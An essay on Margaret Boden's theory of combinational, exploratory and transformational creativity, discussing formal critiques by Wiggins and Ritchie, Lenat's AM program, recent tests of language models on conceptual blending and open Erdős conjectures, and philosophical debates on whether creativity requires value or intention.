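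Wiggins rejects the idea that transformation is always the greater achievement. One composer might find a melody that the rules always allowed but that nobody else's technique could reach. Another might change the rules and so add just one melody to the space. Unless that melody is very important, it is hard to see why the second composer did more than the first. An observer who sees only the finished melodies often could not tell whether the composer explored the space, changed the rules (R) or changed the technique (T).

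The framework also allows a transformation to start as a mistake. If the timid composer's technique sometimes produces a black key, the result breaks R, and Wiggins calls this aberration. When listeners value all the deviant melodies, the composer should extend R to include them. When they value only some, both R and T need to change, and when they value none, the composer should correct T. This works only if E is independent of R, since otherwise nobody could value a melody that broke the rules. Kekulé's ring is an example, because chemists could judge it by whether it explained their data, regardless of the shape they had expected.

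Wiggins adds that a creator must be "in some sense aware" of the rules in order to transform them, and he classes happy accidents separately, as serendipitous creativity. His formal argument requires less, since a search through rule sets only needs the rules in a form that can be read and edited. In his comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), he calls this condition reflection, which essentially means that a system represents itself. He says that tonal music was already transforming itself between Mozart and Wagner, although the composers expressed each change in the terms of the existing system. Schoenberg, in contrast, set out to overthrow the rules.

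### What counts as a transformation

Graeme Ritchie, who worked on computer models of humour at the University of Aberdeen, asked in *The transformational creativity hypothesis* (2006) whether anyone could test Boden's claim that the highest creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. He concluded that the terms "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague for falsifiable claims, but he did not think this prevented anybody from writing creative programs.

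If nobody wrote down an invention's rules in advance, a supporter of the hypothesis can decide how to describe the earlier space after seeing whether people admire the invention. The supporter can describe the space narrowly, so that an admired invention falls outside it, or more broadly, so that one people don't admire counts as exploration. A fair test would have to fix the boundaries of the space first and measure creativity separately.

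Wiggins's framework makes the terms more exact but does not remove this freedom. Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) notes that whether a text counts as a story is often a matter of degree, which is why the framework uses scores from 0 to 1. Wiggins sets the cutoff at 0.5. A shift in taste that raises an odd story's score from 0.49 to 0.51 would therefore enlarge the conceptual space, but a much larger shift, from 0.1 to 0.4, would not.

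Ritchie also found a gap in how the two levels fit together. In Wiggins's model, the upper level searches through single texts in the rule language. But a complete creative system needs rules of membership, search and value, and Wiggins does not say how one text represents all three. Ritchie fixes this by having the upper level search through triples that contain one set of rules of each kind. The fix preserves the conclusion that transformation is a search at a higher level.

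We also need to fix a starting point before we can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration. In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) treat transformation as a form of learning, in which someone replaces one hypothesis with another after more experience. They admit that, in real cases, where preparation ends and exploration begins is subjective. If we start before Kekulé's doze, he changed the rules of chemistry, but if we start after he thought of closed curves, he was exploring a space that already contained rings.

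Chris Thornton's lecture notes *Generative Creativity* (2009) include a similar puzzle for students. An agent performs two transformational operations and then 23 exploratory ones, and students must say when it becomes creative by Boden's criterion. The first operation seems the natural answer, although the best idea may well come at the twenty-fifth, and that idea was impossible under the agent's original rules.

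The philosopher David Novitz made a different criticism of Boden in 1999, arguing that radical inventions can come from recombining familiar things, without anyone transforming a conceptual space. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine is an example. Doctors were already inoculating people with material from smallpox sores, and dairy workers already believed that catching cowpox protected them. In 1796 Jenner combined these ideas by inoculating a boy with cowpox. The vaccine was one of the most important inventions in medicine, and by Boden's classification it looks combinational.

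Boden could answer that Jenner did break a rule, perhaps the rule that protection against a disease had to come from that disease. But it is not clear that doctors held any such rule before Jenner showed that they could do without it. Being free to propose rules after the fact makes the hypothesis hard to test. A better answer is to accept that Jenner combined familiar ideas and give up the claim that transformation always produces the deepest novelty. Boden could still hold that transformation makes possible ideas that could not have been reached by exploring the old space.

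Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, defend transformation but doubt that the ideas it yields were ever impossible. In their view, the benzene ring was a valid idea for Kekulé but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. Their model therefore replaces rules about which ideas are valid with a probability of discovering each idea, which depends on what the person has already found. Transforming the space of ideas means reorganising it so that distant ideas come closer. A thinker who gets stuck can search for a better organisation.

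They accept that this is a search at a higher level, but they expect it to be much slower than ordinary exploration and to have a different goal, since it has to evaluate whole ways of seeing a problem rather than single answers. They also think it happens all the time, as when a teacher tells a beginner to hold a golf club as if it were a bird. Their model fits Kekulé well, because he did think of the ring. But under their model, Boden's contrast between improbable and impossible ideas largely disappears for human thinkers, though it still holds for systems with strict rules, such as the white-key program.

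### How far a change reaches

If exploration and transformation are both searches, a change of rules may count as major when much else depends on the rule, as Boden already thought. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) offers a way to count these dependencies.

They represent a scientific theory as a graph whose points are constraints. An arrow runs from each constraint to each one it depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Constraints that depend on nothing are axioms, and the rest are rules. A constraint's "transformative potential" is the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

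Their main theorem is that the constraint with the greatest potential is always an axiom, provided the graph contains at least one rule. Every rule depends on some other constraint, and everything that depends on the rule also depends on that constraint. Because the rule itself depends on it too, that constraint has at least one more dependent than the rule. We can repeat this step until we reach an axiom. Some axioms can still rank below some rules, since an axiom with one dependent scores lower than a rule with ten.

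Euclid's geometry shows how to count the results that depend on a rule. Suppose the parallel postulate is an axiom, and the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on it. Two results depend on the triangle rule: each angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees, and the angles of a four-sided figure add up to 360 degrees. The postulate then has three dependents and the triangle rule has two. Mathematicians who changed the postulate had to reconsider all three results.

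However, the count depends on how we write the theory down. Given the other usual assumptions, the parallel postulate and the 180-degree rule each imply the other, so a textbook could start from the rule and derive the postulate. The rule would then have three dependents and the postulate none, although the geometry would be the same. The measure is therefore most useful when scientists agree on which assumptions are basic.

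It also counts how many rules might need to change, but not how much their results change. When Einstein's relativity replaced absolute space and time, the formula for momentum changed from mv to mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. This change was foundational, but for an object moving at 1% of the speed of light the two formulas differ by only about 0.005%. Schapiro and colleagues say they want to explain why such discoveries were so transformative, without reconstructing how the scientists made them. They also say the approach may suit formal subjects such as mathematics best.

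Despite these limits, the graph account gives a reason to call an added F sharp a tweak and the loss of the home key a transformation, since many more rules depend on the home key.

### Evolved pictures and AM

Karl Sims's picture program seems to change its rules and William Latham's to follow them, since Sims's could rewrite a whole drawing rule but Latham's could change only the numbers in one. A much simplified drawing rule might set the brightness at each point of a picture to 3x + 2y, which gives a smooth gradient from dark to light. Changing the 3 to a 4 tilts the gradient a little. Putting the whole expression inside a sine function produces repeating stripes instead.

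Bundy's argument applies to both programs. Sims chose the functions and the kinds of mutation in advance, so every picture his program could make belonged to a space he had already defined. That space was much larger than Latham's, and a mutation could change more, because it could wrap a function round the whole expression and affect everything inside it. Even so, Boden's tentative preference for Latham's program suggests that the extent of a change does not determine how creative the result is. In Wiggins's terms, neither program had its own E, since a person chose which pictures to develop.

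AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, looked for interesting mathematical concepts and had rules for judging its own results. Lenat gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, many to do with sets and lists, and more than 200 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new concepts and rating them. The starting concepts did not include number. AM's definition of equal lists required the first items to be equal and the rest of the lists to be equal too. AM loosened this definition by dropping the condition on the first items. Any two lists of the same length satisfy the looser definition, which gave AM a way to reach numbers.

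AM went on to addition, multiplication and prime numbers. It conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It proved neither. These ideas were new to AM but not to mathematics, so at best they were P-creative.

Ritchie and his colleague F. K. Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's descriptions of AM did not match the program closely enough for readers to tell what had produced the discoveries. Lenat could also intervene during a run, for example by naming a concept he recognised. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which its definitions were written. Many mathematical concepts have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to a definition often produces another meaningful concept.

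AM dropped a constraint, as Schoenberg and the non-Euclidean geometers did, and obtained a concept that its old definition of equality could not express. In the Lisp code, this step was a routine edit. Both descriptions are correct, but neither explains why the edit produced an interesting concept when deleting an axiom of group theory usually does not. Lenat and Brown attribute this to the match between concepts and code. Valuable concepts were close to one another in Lisp, so a small edit to one could produce another. In a language where most small changes produced nonsense, AM would have been just as free to change its definitions but would have found far fewer valuable concepts. AM's heuristics became less useful as it moved from sets to numbers, and it could not rewrite them, so Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to change its heuristics as well.

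## What present AI systems show about machine novelty

Lenat typed in AM's hundred or so starting concepts himself, so when the program arrived at prime numbers he could be sure the idea was new to it. This is much harder to check for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it learned to predict text by training on much of what people have written. Researchers have tested such models for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and the evidence is strongest for exploration and weakest for transformation.

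### Combining unrelated things

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, tested the first kind. The group includes the three researchers who represented scientific theories as graphs of constraints. Their 2026 revision covers 35 models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received pairs of well-known but unrelated things, picked at random, and had three tasks:

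- **Association:** connect the two things by a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*, whose swirls depict the Milky Way.
- **Analogy:** find a pattern of relations that both things share, and use it to invent something. A mattress has a cover that hosts dust mites, and a blue whale has a skin that hosts barnacles. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so one model invented a drone that grooms whales.
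- **Blending:** find an abstract description that fits both things, and build a new concept from it. From Adam Smith and bacteria, one model made a "market colony", whose members produce order through local signals without central control.

The scores follow Boden's three conditions. Surprise was the distance in meaning between the things joined, which a program estimated from the text. Originality was the distance from the other answers to the same item. Utility was pass or fail, so a chain with one false statement scored zero on everything. Other language models were the judges. A panel of three judged analogies and blends, and when it was unanimous, human judges agreed with it 75% of the time.

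Seventy-five people recruited online did the same tasks, after the researchers had screened out participants for using AI. They scored below nearly every model. The table gives the share of answers that passed the utility test:

| Task | Models (average of 35) | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

These results don't show that models are more creative than people. Most of the gap comes from differences in how often the answers were valid, and knowing many facts about songs and painters helps particularly in the association task. The models' chains tended to include famous people and places, while people more often used everyday objects and states. People did best at analogy, the task closest to the twelve-year-old's comparison of sleep with knitting. Schapiro and colleagues also note that scientists and artists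 might score higher than the people they recruited.

"Utility" is also a weaker standard than what Boden means by value. The whale drone meets it if the analogy holds and the device is feasible, even if nobody wants one.

Blending was hardest for both groups. For bread and photosynthesis, only one of the leading models produced a description that fitted both. Another described them as a porous mass of carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of a leaf. Once a model had a valid description, it produced a coherent concept 97.1% of the time, so almost all the difficulty was in finding what the two things had in common.

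### Similar answers from different models

Schapiro and colleagues then compared the inventions with one another. Of 2,070 invented concepts, 412 (19.9%) shared at least two properties with something another model had invented from the same pair. Given opera and documentary film, one model proposed a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Such overlap occurred in 37.3% of blends but only 2.6% of analogies. It was more than twice as common between models from the same company as between models from different companies.

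Jiang and colleagues had found something similar in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. Each of the more than 70 models they tested tended to repeat itself, and different models tended to give similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest described time as a weaver.

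Two people can have the same idea independently and both be creative, as Newton and Leibniz were. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their agreement is weak evidence that each produced the idea independently. Their agreement also reduces the statistical surprise that Boden expects from combinations. A reader may be surprised by one docu-opera, but has less reason to be after seeing several other models produce something similar from the same pair.

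### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for exploratory creativity, because the rules are explicit and a proof is either valid or not. Some systems explore by making many small improvements. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

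A harder test uses questions that nobody has answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of these, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. Bloom has criticised people for treating the whole list as a test of AI, because many of its problems were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. An earlier AI project tried 353 formal statements based on the list and settled nine, which came from seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved.

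*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose from 652 open problems as the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help.

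GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, settled two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and the total rose to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
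| Primes that divide sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Sets whose subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Trees inside dense graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two rows show the successes within the fixed budget. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Most of the extra money went on 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures.

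The third conjecture in the table concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if no two subsets have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} meet this condition, but the second has a smaller largest number. Dividing the largest number by the number of subsets, which is 16 for both sets, gives 0.5 for the first and about 0.44 for the second. Mathematicians had already brought this ratio down to about 0.22 with larger sets. Erdős conjectured, in a problem that dates from 1931, that the ratio could not come arbitrarily close to zero, but Astra showed that it could.

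Astra's proof used sequences of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it using lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions. They therefore knew that the proofs were correct before they knew how much in them was new.

A solution can be correct without being novel, even when the problem is famous. Adamczewski and Bloom think a solution to one of these 68 conjectures would very probably contain important new ideas, but they allow that a small change of method that everyone had missed might solve a hard problem. Solutions often rearrange existing techniques, and experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

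In Boden's terms, these results are exploratory. The checker accepted only a proof of the exact conjecture stated, from Lean's three standard axioms, so every successful proof lay in a space that the rules had already defined, as did the proofs found by the Argonne theorem provers that Bundy discussed. A model could introduce new concepts in a proof, and some of them might change how mathematicians think about a subject, but the checker does not test for that or for whether the model has found a better question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right lemmas to prove is often much harder for him than proving them.

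### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger body of work, 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts it chose to publish into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

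The mathematician Terence Tao had complained earlier in the year that, when announcing such results, companies publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Reporting the number of attempts addresses that complaint, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the standard procedure did not produce some of the most striking results, including a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. People had edited the write-up of the zeta function result to make it easier to read.

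OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, Retraction Watch reported. One contained an argument with a sign error, and the other two depended on that argument. The company also corrected 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

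Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which means a computer has checked their logic. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended problem and that nobody had solved it before. The rest need human readers to check the proofs themselves. An outside group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

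The Erdős problems provide a partial check from outside the company. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, tracks results on its page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures, all of which had been open in August, as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone. OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. Bloom had chosen the conjectures before anyone knew which ones a machine could solve, so OpenAI could not have picked them to suit its model. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can find things in an existing mathematical space that experts had looked for and missed. It does not show what OpenAI's model would have achieved under Epoch's budget.

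### Whether a language model can change the rules

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, accept that language models can combine and explore, but argue that they cannot reach transformational creativity. Their subject is the AI agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it can use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. The argument has four steps:

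1. A language model produces text by estimating what is likely to come next, given the human writing it learned from.
2. An agent chooses its actions in the same way, so it follows the rules it has learned for a subject.
3. Its tools embody people's present understanding of the subject. If the agent writes a new tool, the tool is more output from the same model.
4. An agent can therefore work between the examples it has seen, or extend them, but it cannot leave the dimensions in which they lie.

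They call the missing ability "hyperpolation". A system that has seen only points on a flat sheet of paper can fill the gaps between them or continue the pattern towards the edge. Hyperpolation would mean reaching a point above the paper, as Pappus did when he lifted his triangle out of the plane.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "likely" to "cannot". A program restricted to a piano's white keys will never play an F sharp, but a language model gives some probability to every possible next word, unless its operators exclude the least likely ones. A rule-breaking idea is therefore improbable for the model but not impossible, which is how Luke and Cronin describe the benzene ring for Kekulé. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from the human patterns they first learned, and companies now train models extensively on whether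 their answers are correct.

They also say that a model of human language has the same limits as humans. Those limits would still leave room for transformation, since humans wrote twelve-tone music and invented non-Euclidean geometry. The written record also includes methods for transformation, such as "drop a constraint".

Franceschelli and Musolesi are more convincing about testing. In the one kind of test they describe, researchers train a system on examples with a certain number of dimensions and then see whether it can handle one more. But somebody has to design the extra dimension in advance, which already takes transformational creativity. They call the general problem open and "potentially unsolvable", and suggest that we may have to wait until an agent starts a new artistic style or invents a new kind of programming. If they are right, no experiment has tested the claim that agents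 cannot transform a space, and it rests on reasoning about how agents work.

For *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) wrote a procedure for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity and ran experiments in which language models followed it. They describe a problem in terms of requirements that must hold and assumptions that may change. In the exploratory procedure, the model improves an existing solution without changing the assumptions. In the transformational procedure, it first proposes different assumptions and then looks for a solution under them. For a one-lane bridge, the requirement might be that cars never meet head-on, and the assumption might be that they cross in the order they arrive. Without that assumption, they could cross in groups.

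The bridge was one of three design tasks. The others were to set electricity prices that reduce peak demand and to bring different social groups into contact. Ten doctoral students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure scored highest of seven methods on the bridge (0.68, against 0.65 for the next best) and on electricity (0.62 against 0.56). The differences are small, and each method produced only ten solutions per task. On the social task, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, included for comparison, scored higher than GPT-4o did with any of the procedures.

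The results were quite different when Qwen3-14B, a small open model, proposed scientific hypotheses on 100 tasks. The exploratory procedure ranked first of seven methods, winning 32.7% of its comparisons with the others. The transformational procedure ranked sixth, with 17.3%. It won 54.2% of its comparisons with a version that left out the rule change, slightly more than the 50% expected if the change had no effect.

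Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani found that the transformational procedure sometimes failed because the model produced a promising change of assumption but left it out of the final hypothesis. For a selection of these failures, they made the model spell out a consequence of the new assumption, and the average rank rose from seventh to between second and third. This fits Boden's account of how Kekulé came to take the ring seriously.

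The experiments show that a model can carry out the steps of changing a rule when instructed to, and that this sometimes helps. It is doubtful that the results are "transformational", because the procedure keeps only changes that preserve the original task. Most of these are probably small adjustments, closer to adding an F sharp than to giving up the home key. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B are also much less capable than the models that worked on the Erdős problems, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could do.

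### New to the model, new to the world

Boden could say that the girl's remark about sleep was P-creative because she stipulated that the girl had never read *Macbeth*. A language model has almost certainly processed *Macbeth* and much commentary on it. If the model compared sleep to knitting, we would suspect it got the comparison from Shakespeare.

For people, P-creativity is usually easier to establish than H-creativity, because finding out what one person knew is easier than searching all of history. Turing's college, for example, could believe that he had reached his theorem independently. For a language model, the two are almost equally hard to establish. The model may have learned any idea that is in the written record, so we can't credit it with a rediscovery as readily as we would a student. To show that an idea was new to the model, we usually have to show that nobody had published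 it.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that he had missed. The search was useful, but the ideas belonged to the people who had written the papers.

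Suppose some biologists discuss their unpublished findings with a model, and the company behind the model later announces a similar discovery as partly the model's own. A literature search would not settle who had the idea first, because part of the record would be in the biologists' conversations with the model. To decide what the model had contributed, investigators would have to compare those conversations with the result.

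Other results combine existing ideas in a new way. Scientific American reported that one of Astra's mathematical results was less novel than it first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". He can be right by Boden's definition, since combining familiar ideas is one of her three kinds of creativity. Readers who did not know the two papers would have given Astra too much credit.

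Expert opinion is only a partial safeguard against misjudging novelty. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write research ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 experts carry out ideas from both sources, each spending over 100 hours on one. When reviewers judged the finished projects, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty, and the model's lead disappeared.

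Reviewers can only compare an idea with the work they know, and a reviewer who only asks whether a proposal seems new has little reason to look for the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi, in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), therefore asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit.

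The Erdős set avoids part of this difficulty. The models Epoch had tested by late October were trained on text from no later than June 2026. As far as Epoch knows, nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures by then, so a complete proof cannot have come from a known solution in the training data. This is better evidence of H-creativity than most human inventors could offer. But it applies only to the proof as a whole, and only to subjects where people have listed the unsolved problems, which excludes the writing of metaphors.

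### Whether the categories still fit

Dee Matthews, an artist at the University of the Arts London, argues in a short workshop paper, *Disclosure and Dissolution* (2026), that Boden's categories no longer fit AI because Boden built them around a human creator. For a human, transformation is rare and takes effort, but AI produces work so fast and in such volume that people may start calling too much of it transformational. Matthews also thinks universities find the categories comforting. If whatever a model does is combination or exploration, teachers can describe it as sophisticated search, conclude that it is not really creative and go on as before.

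That inference would misuse Boden's account. She counted combination and exploration as full creativity, and she thought that even the most original artists and scientists spend most of their time exploring. A teacher who dismisses a proof of an open conjecture as mere exploration would have to dismiss most of mathematics too. The claim that the categories assume a human creator is also only partly right. *The Creative Mind* is about people, but its definitions refer to ideas and rules, and Boden applied them to programs from the start.

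Boden's categories are worth keeping mainly because they separate claims that people otherwise confuse. "AI is now creative" could mean that models can link a whale with a mattress, settle a conjecture from 1931, or found a new branch of mathematics. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, and accepting the second doesn't require accepting the third. Speed also makes the distinction between P- and H-creativity more useful, because when a model produces hundreds of papers, people have to find out which of the ideas are new.

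Matthews, who works with AI as a partner, has a stronger point in saying that Boden has no category for this kind of collaboration. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve chose the problems, learned how to improve their prompts, and found that AlphaEvolve worked better when they encouraged it. Boden's definition of P-creativity refers to the mind or system that has the idea, but gives no rule for deciding which one that is when a person and a program reach the idea together.

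## Whether creativity needs value, intention or consciousness

Someone can accept that GPT-6 Astra settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle and still deny that it was creative, on the grounds that it did not mean to do anything, did not understand what it was doing or was not conscious of doing it. These objections are about whatever produced the proofs, so better proofs would not answer them. Boden's value condition seems more straightforward, since people can judge a proof or a picture without knowing where it came from, but philosophers dispute that condition too.

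### Torture devices and failed theories

Boden gives little argument for including value in her definition. In the *Precis* she says that to call an idea creative is to say it is interesting as well as new. In *Creativity without Value* (2018), the philosophers Hills and Bird want to drop the value condition. One of their examples is a torturer who regularly devises new methods of torment. People can call him creative without meaning it as praise, and his imagination only makes what he does worse.

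David Novitz, who also criticised Boden's account of radical inventions, denied that anything bad could be creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is implausible because "evil creativity" is not a contradiction in terms. Paisley Livingston and Berys Gaut set weaker conditions. Livingston requires only that a creative thing be effective for its intended purpose, and Gaut requires that it be good of its kind. A new rack, for example, can be good as an instrument of torture even though torture is bad.

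A new weapon that works is valuable to the army that owns it and disastrous for the people it hits, which raises the question of who has to value it for it to count as creative. Gaut's condition lets us call the weapon creative without taking sides. So does Boden's view that value depends on culture, as long as we say whose standards we are using. Otherwise the value condition excludes almost nothing, since nearly everything is valuable to somebody.

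Hills and Bird reply to Gaut with the example of a torturer who devises a rack that kills its victims before they have suffered much. The rack is a bad method of torture and does not give him what he wanted, but he may still have been creative in devising it. They also cite Girolamo Saccheri, who in 1733 published several attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. All failed and later mathematicians ignored them, but historians still recognise them as creative. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, but he also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun was cool and inhabited. Hills and Bird argue that the same powerful imagination produced all these ideas, so it makes no sense to call it creativity only when he was right.

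Boden can accept much of this, because she defines creativity as an ability, and people with an ability do not succeed every time. Herschel, for example, had valuable ideas as well as worthless ones. But Hills and Bird also hold that a person whose ideas are all worthless could be creative, which is harder for Boden to accommodate. She can partly respond by counting interesting ideas as valuable, since Saccheri's failed attempts were at least interesting. But if interesting failures count as valuable, the value condition excludes little more than gibberish.

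The usual argument that creativity requires value is Kant's remark that there can be original nonsense. Hills and Bird answer that this shows only that originality is not enough. A meaningless string of letters may fail to be creative because nobody had to imagine anything to produce it, rather than because it has no value. Their definition replaces value with imagination. It also requires a creative person to have many new ideas and the motivation to carry them through.

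Replacing value with imagination may make little difference to whether machines count as creative. The value condition does not exclude them, since galleries such as the Tate have shown AARON's pictures, and Astra's proofs answered questions that mathematicians cared about. Imagination might not exclude them either, because Hills and Bird describe it broadly as searching a space of possibilities, which is much how Wiggins describes an exploratory program. Motivation is a more serious obstacle, because it raises the question of whether a machine can act on purpose.

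### A snowflake, a spill and a program

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote a case that Gaut used in 2010. Gaut says that if you knocked over some paints in a studio and they happened to form a beautiful, original painting on a canvas, you would not be creative, because the painting was pure luck. A snowflake can likewise be new, intricate and beautiful without anyone having made it.

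According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut thinks creative people express their agency through choice, evaluation, understanding and judgement. The snowflake has no agent behind it. The spill does, but that person was not trying to make a painting, so philosophers who want to exclude both have to require an intention as well as an agent.

Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, say that AI art may be new and beautiful, but that real creativity expresses agency. They defend this requirement by pointing out that calling people creative praises them, and that we do not praise people for things they are not responsible for. A creative torturer is a difficulty for this argument, since nobody praises him. But people do hold him responsible, and may blame him more for his ingenuity, so the argument still works if it is about credit and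 blame rather than praise alone.

However, Gaut himself says the intention cannot be an exact plan, because the maker must start out partly ignorant of the result or of how to reach it. Accidents can also contribute. Alexander Fleming did not intend a mould to get into his petri dish, just as you did not intend to spill the paint. Boden says the mould excited him because he already knew how useful a substance that killed bacteria would be. If you noticed what the paint had done, kept the canvas and practised spilling, people would start to give you some credit too.

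A program that makes pictures is unlike both the snowflake and the spill. Its pictures are not flukes, because it can produce more good ones, but it is doubtful that it intends anything. Some people keep the intention requirement by crediting the programmers or the person who typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues object that none of these people can accurately envision what the system will produce. That objection is not quite enough, because on Gaut's account painters cannot fully foresee their work either. A better objection is that the prompt determines so little of the picture. Someone who asks for "a calm still life in ethereal blue" chooses a subject, a mood and a colour, and leaves everything else to the program.

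Pearson and colleagues conclude that creativity does not require intention. They start from a comparison by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and genes and experience tuned Neil Young to write his songs, whether or not he consciously intends each one. They add that a creative system must be able to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. An intention is one sign of this ability. Other signs are a long record of success, a design meant for the purpose, or a habit of adjusting to obstacles. The spill fails the test because one lucky spill gives no reason to expect another.

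Snowflakes are harder for Pearson and colleagues to exclude. Clouds reliably produce new and beautiful ones every winter. Pearson and colleagues can exclude clouds by requiring a goal, as they do at one point. But they also support their account by noting that people call evolution creative, and evolution has no goal either. They have to either stop counting evolution as creative or accept that clouds are creative too.

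They also offer evidence from language, since the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. They admit that some writers who use the phrase may be denying that AI is creative. It is also a label for software that makes pictures and music, and people can use it that way without having a view on the question.

A program searching for a proof has a better claim to creativity than a cloud. It has a goal, tries something else when the checker rejects a step, and stops when the proof is complete. Its agency is thin, since people set the goal and the program presumably does not mind failing. But that is enough to distinguish it from the snowflake and the spill, the cases that made intention seem necessary. Thin agency does not answer the argument from credit and blame, because people still hold the engineers responsible for what a program does. Anyone who excludes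 such programs for lack of agency therefore has to show that creativity must deserve credit, and evolution is again a difficult case for that view.

### Four arguments against creative computers

In the last chapter of *The Creative Mind*, Boden considers four arguments that a computer could never really be creative. All of them are about intelligence in general, so if any of them worked, it would also show that computers cannot think.

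The American philosopher John Searle made two of the arguments Boden discusses in 1980. One, the brain-stuff argument, is that nerve tissue can support intelligence, whereas metal and silicon cannot. Boden says this could be true, but that we have no particular reason to believe it. Nobody would guess from looking at the grey mush of a brain that it can support intelligence. As far as we understand how brains do it, the explanation is what the tissue does, such as passing signals along a nerve fibre. Another material might do the same job, and only research can tell us whether one does.

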